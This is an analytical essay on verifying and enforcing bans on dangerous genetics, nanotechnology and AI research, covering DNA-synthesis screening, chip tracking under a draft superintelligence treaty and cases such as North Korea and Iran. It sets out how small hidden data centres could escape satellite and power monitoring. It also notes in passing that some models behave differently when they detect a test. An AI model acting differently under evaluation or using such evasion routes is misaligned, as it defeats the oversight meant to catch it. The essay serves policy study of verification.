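Governments and foundations could refuse to pay for forbidden research and audit the projects they do support. This would affect most university biologists, who depend on grants. It would not stop a scientist with private money, and grant applicants disclose only what they want funders to know. Financial records are more useful for tracking people already under suspicion than for identifying new suspects.

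Scientists normally publish their results, so a gap in the literature can be evidence of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on it in American journals. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A ban would weaken this signal, because law-abiding scientists would also stop publishing on the forbidden subject. Analysts could still notice if a group of specialists stopped publishing altogether without apparently changing jobs.

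The most promising way to detect secret work in genetics is to monitor the supply of synthetic DNA. Biologists often order DNA by sending its sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Relatively few companies serve many laboratories, so checking orders is much easier than inspecting every laboratory. Jason Gammack, an industry executive, describes the screening process in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match of concern, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

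Screening is better at keeping dangerous material from unknown customers than at enforcing a ban on research. It probably would not have exposed any of the three private projects. Aum Shinrikyo grew natural bacteria, He Jiankui was editing a human gene, and nobody has reported that the Reedley laboratory ordered suspicious DNA. A biologist with a respectable employer and a plausible explanation might also pass the customer check, as Biopreparat's scientists might have. Orders for the components of mirror life may be easier to interpret, because few laboratories buy them in large amounts.

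### The law on DNA screening in 2026

Most screening began voluntarily. Many of the leading companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow a common procedure, which Gammack calls useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may take customers from one that screens. This competitive problem explains why companies in the industry have asked for regulation, and AI developers face the same problem over pausing.

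On 5 November 2026 the US government made it a condition of federal research funding that scientists buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it in their own laboratories, from approved suppliers that check their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

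Other American experts quoted by 王 welcomed the policy but pointed out its limits. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it covers only researchers with federal funding, though he hoped suppliers would start to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said it applies only in the United States. The policy also covers only new DNA-making machines, not those already in laboratories, and scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Endy doubted whether the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would have enough money to do the work in time.

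A law could cover privately funded customers too. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene-synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. Congress had not passed it when the federal policy came out. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urged legislators to close the gap with existing text. California has considered its own bill, but Gammack warns that customers could easily avoid rules that vary by state.

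The technical standard is also changing. Comparison with known pathogens works less well for unfamiliar sequences, and AI is helping biologists design more of them. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October American screeners were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. That is much harder to judge, and eleven days before the deadline the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

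Screening could still spread beyond the United States without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put similar pressure on countries outside the treaty. The pressure to screen would be weaker, because a foreign company could screen only its American orders or do without American customers.

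### Why nanotechnology is harder to find

Inspectors looking for a nuclear weapons programme can search for reactors and enrichment plants, and can find traces of enriched uranium in dust wiped from surfaces. A programme to build molecular assemblers would not need such distinctive sites or materials.

A secret nanotechnology project would probably use simple carbon compounds that ordinary chemical suppliers sell. Its instruments might include scanning probe microscopes, which can move single atoms with a very fine tip. Researchers at IBM used one in 1989 to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Universities and companies now use these microscopes to study chips, batteries and catalysts, so owning one would not be evidence of breaking the ban. Much of the design work would take place on ordinary computers, and the rest of the project might fit into a few rooms of a university chemistry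 department or a chip manufacturer's research centre.

The final step might also be hard to notice. Joy pointed out that the last stage of proving a technology is not always "large and hard", as it was for the atomic bomb, and he thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly. A machine too small to see could make its first copy inside a sealed container, with no sign visible from outside.

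Nobody can be sure what a nanotechnology laboratory close to success would look like. Nuclear inspectors learned their job at working reactors and enrichment plants, but nanotechnology inspectors would have to rely on theorists' designs, which a successful project might not follow. A broad definition of suspicious work would require them to investigate much of chemistry and electronics, and a narrower one might exclude the project they were looking for.

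An escaped replicator might be easier to detect than the research behind it. Hughes cites calculations by the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas, who found that replicators consuming the biosphere would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Their heat would be one warning. Monitoring for such signs could help limit an accident after the ban had failed to prevent it.

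The authorities may have their best chance of detecting secret work on an assembler before the first one is built. If the sceptics are right about how hard an assembler is to build, the first project will need many specialists and years of funding, perhaps from a government. Intelligence agencies could look for chemists, physicists and engineers who had moved to the same place and stopped publishing, and hope for a defector like Pasechnik. That chance would end once the project succeeded, because a working assembler could build others in any building with electricity and ordinary chemicals.

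## Detecting secret work in AI and robotics

A secret assembler project might leave outsiders almost nothing to look for, but developers of the most advanced AI need equipment that is hard to hide. They train their largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from very few producers, so Joy's claim that GNR needs no rare materials is partly wrong for the largest AI systems.

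### Why the largest systems are easier to police

A computer trains a model by adjusting the model's weights until its output improves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains that AI companies spend heavily on computing because more of it has reliably produced more capable models.

Most AI chips come from one chain of suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think governments could monitor this chain fairly easily and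 that a secret project would find it very hard to copy. They acknowledge that China is developing its own suppliers.

The chips also use a great deal of power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes. A site of that size needs heavy transmission lines and large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Because advanced AI needs so many chips and so much power, it has far fewer possible violators than genetics, at least for now.

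### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computing power that developers use.

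The unit for training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic. The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| What the draft limits | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
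| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The ban on training new models would start below the amount of computing that some developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount can achieve. They set a separate limit for existing models because anyone can already download many of the large ones.

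The two kinds of limit support each other. Under favourable assumptions, a small unmonitored group with 16 H100s could reach the level that requires approval, 10^22 operations, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level, 10^24. The limit on chips would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and put them in monitored sites. The owners could keep the chips and continue to run existing models. Scher and colleagues' own timetable is less demanding. Officials would monitor sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth, but they would have two years to cover the smallest sites.

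Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or spread training across many small sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

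Countries that stayed out could not own or operate the controlled chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, though non-members could still rent computing in members' monitored sites. The draft also authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, force against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it already admits nuclear inspectors.

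An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the draft agreement and could act only if all its members agreed. Either country could therefore veto a challenge inspection of its own territory. In this respect, the inspections would be weaker than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which an accused country cannot block alone. But inspectors would get into a site within 24 hours, much sooner than the convention guarantees.

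American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make up for some of this weakness by watching each other's countries. Each can study satellite pictures and recruit informants without the other's permission, but pictures cannot show what a chip is calculating.

Scher and colleagues believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warn that advances in AI could undermine it. They admit the political will does not yet exist. The US-China talks of 2026 produced no limit on computing power.

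### Three tasks for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well governments could enforce such limits. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that has campaigned for an AI safety treaty, and Koopmanschap helped write an earlier proposal for a global "pause button". They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones.

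Inspectors can monitor known chips by stationing people and cameras at a site, measuring its power use, and repeating some of the declared work to check the results. They can also slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did, so slower cables could prevent training while leaving existing services online. Chips might eventually report their own activity, but Scher and colleagues expect a secure version to take two to five years to develop. If these measures fail, inspectors can have the site's power cut off.

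Officials would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Governments could also halt production, which is a reliable fallback because only a handful of factories make the essential parts.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with, because nobody can switch off a site without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

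Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that held only 15 per cent of them. Governments could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. The police could demand sales records, and inspectors could use them to trace chips to buildings. Secret government projects have probably bought most of their chips through sellers who keep records. But smugglers keep no records, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

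Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that investigators also look for data centres using information from suppliers of their specialised components. They also propose that inspectors check building designs, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure a declared site has no hidden rooms.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

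Cooling explains much of the difference. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents could be only about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or chillers normally used for much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 would need cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. The table combines descriptions of the sites with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long each would need to reach the amount of training the draft bans.

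| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large site with heavy power lines |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks without standing out in a satellite picture. Electricity records would not reliably expose it either. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kilowatts, which would not look unusual among the millions of business customers in the United States alone. For smaller sites, the draft agreement depends on sales records, informants and owners reporting their own chips.

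These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment makes every physical sign less reliable, and a government is best equipped to attempt it because it controls its own territory and utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors could not completely rule it out. They also note that their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but outsiders cannot say how much smaller.

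### What happens as AI needs fewer chips

A site too small to find is dangerous only if its chips can produce a dangerous model. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one H100 chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a hidden site with 1,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10^25 in a year. That is about 30 times the draft's limit and somewhat more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. With 2025 methods, such a site would probably not produce superintelligence.

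Better training methods would let a secret project do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, a project that now requires the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips would require 1,000 after about two years and 100 after about four. Satellites can find a site of the original size, but 100 chips would fit in a shipping container.

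The computing needed may not fall steadily. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar advance could make the agreement's limits obsolete before inspectors could lower them.

As AI development needs less computing, finding hidden chips is therefore the first task at which inspectors will fail. Controlling and tracking chips also become more expensive, but inspectors can still watch each chip they know about. If tracking works, the hidden stock cannot grow, and its chips will gradually wear out. But better AI methods could make the surviving chips more useful faster than the others wear out.

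This is the reason to ban research as well as large training runs. Suppose a research ban slowed the improvement from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.3. It would then take nearly nine years, instead of two, for the project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents to need only 1,000. The 1.3 is invented, but the example shows how much the useful life of chip-based detection depends on stopping research.

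### Checking research itself

Much of this research needs very few chips, which makes it hard to detect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements to pretraining used in two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. The draft agreement, which Barnett wrote with three others, leaves groups of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored, so a small team could discover a better way to train AI while obeying every limit on chips.

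However, the count gives every improvement equal weight, and a team also has to find out whether its idea works in a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a draft led by Scher (2026), reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in larger ones. Some of the most valuable improvements also have different effects at different scales. A secret team without many chips might therefore be unable to prove that a promising idea works.

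Inspectors could watch the researchers instead of the chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them matter. The draft estimated that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred were critical. With numbers this small, governments could keep track of many of these people, but a secret project would need to recruit only a few hundred. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger, and it still took a defector to reveal its size.

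Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a research ban. Five of these, such as educating researchers about the rules, would support compliance but are not verification in the usual sense. Eight of the 28 are aimed at secret projects. They include whistleblowing, interviews, intelligence work, sting operations and international search warrants. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable.

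He considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising of these. An engineer in a secret project may fear superintelligence as much as the inspectors do. The draft agreement would protect informants from retaliation, cancel secrecy clauses in their contracts, and offer them and their families asylum. It does not offer rewards, because governments might see them as payments for betraying one's country. Scher is more open to rewards, and notes that the US scheme for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

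American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had worked on banned subjects or still worked on related ones. They could ask what the researchers had done since the ban began and compare the responses with their colleagues' answers. A researcher's own government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. That could protect an honest scientist from foreign pressure, but someone with a secret to report would be unlikely to do so in front of their own government's official.

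Twelve of the methods are for companies and laboratories that inspectors already know about, such as OpenAI. Auditors could work inside them full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert people only when it found something suspicious, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had given the system all its code and had not found a way to fool it.

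Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its permitted work does not explain. This is like comparing Iraq's imports with its hospitals' needs, but less precise, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the computing and data that went into it. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

Another five methods apply to monitored chips. The most useful may be reviewing training code for new techniques. A secret team could discover a technique on its own small computer, but could not then use it at a large monitored site without revealing it. The review does not help if the team has a large hidden site.

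The last three methods aim to stop dangerous knowledge, or AI that can do research, from being developed or spreading. For example, companies could protect their models and methods from theft, but Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a determined government.

Some of these checks would be hard for a democracy to accept. Scher proposes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and, in some cases, secure offices that ban personal phones. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance or political repression. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, a more cautious view than the draft's claim that technical means are sufficient.

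### When AI does the research

Most of these methods assume that people do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project now generally needs both experts and chips. If AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

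Whistleblowers and interviews would become much less useful if AI systems did the research. A project that once required hundreds of scientists might need only a few technicians, who could be chosen for loyalty. Governments could not track the AI systems as they might track human scientists, because an operator can copy a model in minutes and run a small one on an ordinary computer.

If AI systems did the research, inspectors could read everything they wrote without violating anyone's privacy, and software could search those records for banned work. But this works only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Running a model requires far fewer chips than training it, so a small hidden site could carry on banned research. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem for this reason.

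The timing of an agreement therefore matters. According to the draft, existing models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research. Inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training and let companies run the models they already had. Once existing models can do advanced research, inspectors also have to check what those models are doing, which is harder. A ban adopted after that point would begin with dangerous systems already in use and perhaps copied.

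### Why ordinary robots are harder to single out

Chips are much less useful for detecting forbidden work on robots. Robots contain motors, gears, sensors, batteries and small computers, which many companies make and which also go into cars, drones and household appliances. Production of a few components is more concentrated. China, for example, makes most of the world's powerful rare-earth magnets, but many electric cars and other machines also use them, so an order for magnets would not reveal a secret robotics project.

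A forbidden machine might also look exactly like a permitted one. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc already uses its robots, with human help, to make more robots. A step towards the self-copying machines Joy feared might be mostly better software for the same arms. An inspector would have to examine the software and find out which tasks still required people, because counting the arms would show no change.

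The draft agreement permits research on robots for specific tasks and would restrict robots mainly through its limits on the AI that controls them. If that AI needed a very large training run, inspectors could detect the work in the same way as any other large AI project. But developers can train useful robot-control systems with far less computing, and a finished system may run on a small computer inside the robot.

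A self-sufficient population of robots would be easier to notice. It would have to mine and refine metals, generate power and make its own computer chips, which now requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. A secret project could avoid most of this by buying parts, but the robots would then depend on human suppliers and could not multiply without them. Inspectors would be most likely to find such a project if it tried to make its own advanced chips.

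## Punishing violations and policing everyone

When inspectors find a forbidden project, somebody still has to stop it. A willing government can prosecute a company or a scientist in its own courts, but other governments have to judge a government that breaks the ban, and some of them may be its allies.

### Who judges a government

Under the nuclear treaty, the 35-country board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first votes on whether a country has broken its inspection agreement, and can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force. Either decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it.

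A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to block action against itself. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, so the proposal would have failed without a veto, but the United States could have blocked it even if it had enough votes. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, either the United States or China could likewise block a decision against itself.

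Permanent members of the UN Security Council also use their vetoes to protect allies. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, concluded that Syria's government had used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate the following month. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted, by 82 to 24, to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia could not veto that decision, which needed only a two-thirds majority of the members voting. A GNR treaty could likewise let a body without vetoes decide who had broken the rules. That body could not force anyone to punish a violator, but governments could cite its findings when imposing their own sanctions.

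Governments can also punish a country for a violation it is not committing. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had banned weapons. UN inspectors had asked for more time, and the Security Council had not authorised the invasion. The invaders found no stockpiles. Such mistakes would be easier to make under a GNR ban, because a microscope or a vat of bacteria is weaker evidence of a violation than a stock of nerve gas.

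### North Korea's withdrawal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It has to describe the events, but nobody else has to agree with the description.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it declared, and in early 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On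 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

The IAEA board reported the case to the Security Council that February, but China opposed sanctions and the Council imposed none until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council tightened the sanctions after further tests, and by the end of 2017 they covered most of the country's exports. North Korea kept its weapons, and outside analysts estimate it has about 50. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

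Delay helped North Korea, because attacking it became much more dangerous once it had a bomb. A country leaving a GNR ban might need far less time than North Korea did. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could exceed the draft superintelligence agreement's training limit in about three hours. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the nuclear treaty, but set no penalty.

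A country that never joined a ban hasn't broken a promise, so its critics have to rely on trade and diplomatic pressure, and they may want its help with something else. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed support against al-Qaeda, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their export restrictions.

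### Iran: inspections, sanctions and bombing

Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found it in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

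The attacks also ended most inspections. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, blaming the agency for failing to condemn the attacks. An Iranian spokesman now argues that the supposed violation is a result of the bombing. The bombing may explain why Iran has refused access since June 2025, but the IAEA board made its original finding before the bombing began.

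The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this. The bombing destroyed the plants that inspectors had been able to monitor and left the inspectors knowing less about the material. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again.

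Sanctions have also lost much of their force. After the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council passed a series of sanctions, which it suspended under a nuclear deal in 2015. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could force their return by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this process to bring the sanctions back in September 2025. But Russia and China rejected the move as illegal, and China buys most of Iran's exported oil. A GNR treaty could also make penalties automatic, though the great powers would be unlikely to accept such penalties for themselves.

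On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

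The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iranian legislators have drafted bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a senior member of parliament said on 23 November that they would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

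Force may still have delayed an Iranian bomb. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The article also quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister refusing access to the sites until the war is over for good. He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well the American weapons had worked.

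His suspicion points to a problem for future inspections. Both wars began within a day of an IAEA finding or report, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing does not prove that the agency's work caused the attacks, but other governments may fear that information they give inspectors will help somebody bomb them. A government that compares Iran with North Korea might also conclude that a violator is safest once it has built a weapon.

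Bombing would work better against some GNR violations than others. An attacker could destroy a large data centre, and its owner would struggle to replace the chips, but a copy of the model's weights might survive elsewhere. Bombing a laboratory might not destroy a dangerous culture, because a biologist could carry it away in a pocket. Attacking the United States, China or Russia could start a nuclear war.

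### Resolution 1540 and private violators

Governments have found it easier to agree on punishing private groups. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, though the authorities kept him under house arrest for several years. That April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, partly in response to Khan's network.

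The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials, guard them, and control their export. The permanent members gave up nothing by voting for it, since it does not restrict their own weapons.

A committee of the Council's members collects reports on what each state has done. By 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one, but a report may show only that a country has passed a law. The committee cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a government that does nothing. In its reviews, it has found persistent gaps, particularly in how countries account for and secure biological materials. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" controls without defining those terms. A poor country with few laboratories may also have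 more urgent uses for its inspectors and customs officers.

When He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, China had no specific law against it, so in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Legislators made it a specific crime the following year. Under a GNR ban, every country would need such a law before the first violation, along with police and prosecutors who understood it. Resolution 1540 is a model for requiring such laws, but it covers only weapons, so the Security Council would have to pass a new resolution to cover an assembler or a superintelligence built for profit.

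### Hughes's alternative

Hughes thought governments should regulate GNR instead of banning it, through international agencies with the power to inspect. Violators would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. The agencies would monitor scientific publications for dangerous research and require some papers to pass a security review before publication. He also cited a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to fit every DNA-making machine with an electronic locator, program it not to make dangerous sequences, and sell it only to approved laboratories.

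One of Hughes's models was the protection of patents and copyrights. Governments have to stop their own firms from violating these rights or face trade sanctions. A country that wins a dispute at the World Trade Organization can retaliate with tariffs without asking the Security Council. This system has weakened since he wrote, because the United States has blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now delay the penalty indefinitely by appealing.

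Hughes conceded most of the obstacles. Governments and companies did not want to open their laboratories, and corporate interests weakened existing international rules. Facilities were also shrinking. He thought that even inspections at any time and place were losing their value, and that the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI. He was too pessimistic about AI, which now depends on enormous data centres. The UN had also been unable to muster enough force to stop the killing in Darfur, Sudan. He admitted that the powerful agencies he proposed might sound as quixotic as a ban, but said that "we really have no other choice."

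His plan has one advantage over a ban on whole fields, which is that governments would keep the medicines and industries. It does much less to solve enforcement, because regulators would still have to find the dangerous work they did not permit, and a permanent member could still veto the punishment.

### Kurzweil's totalitarianism objection

Hughes believed that open societies would be better at spotting dangerous research because unions, campaigners and journalists can raise the alarm. Kurzweil feared that enforcing a ban would destroy such societies. According to the Foresight Institute's *Panel discussion on GNR technologies held in Washington, D.C*, he said at a December 2001 panel with Joy that relinquishment "would require a Brave New World type of totalitarian government". He repeated in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) that stopping GNR was not feasible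 without a totalitarian system.

He was discussing a ban on broad fields, and expected researchers to continue in secret unless the state watched everyone who might do so. He also claimed that a routine college bioengineering laboratory could already make a pathogen more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If so, his argument applies even to a narrow ban on making such pathogens, because the authorities would have to watch the same laboratories.

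Kurzweil did not think every restriction led to tyranny. In 2005 he and Joy condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Scientific organisations could refuse to publish a paper without putting anyone under surveillance, though they could not recall one already online.

A totalitarian government would not reliably enforce a ban. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and ran the largest known illegal biological weapons programme. Secret police can stop private scientists from breaking the ban, but they also help a government hide its own violations.

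### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if one person could easily cause mass destruction. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The US government might try to ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without revealing the danger. Students shut out of their subject would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

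Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

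- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

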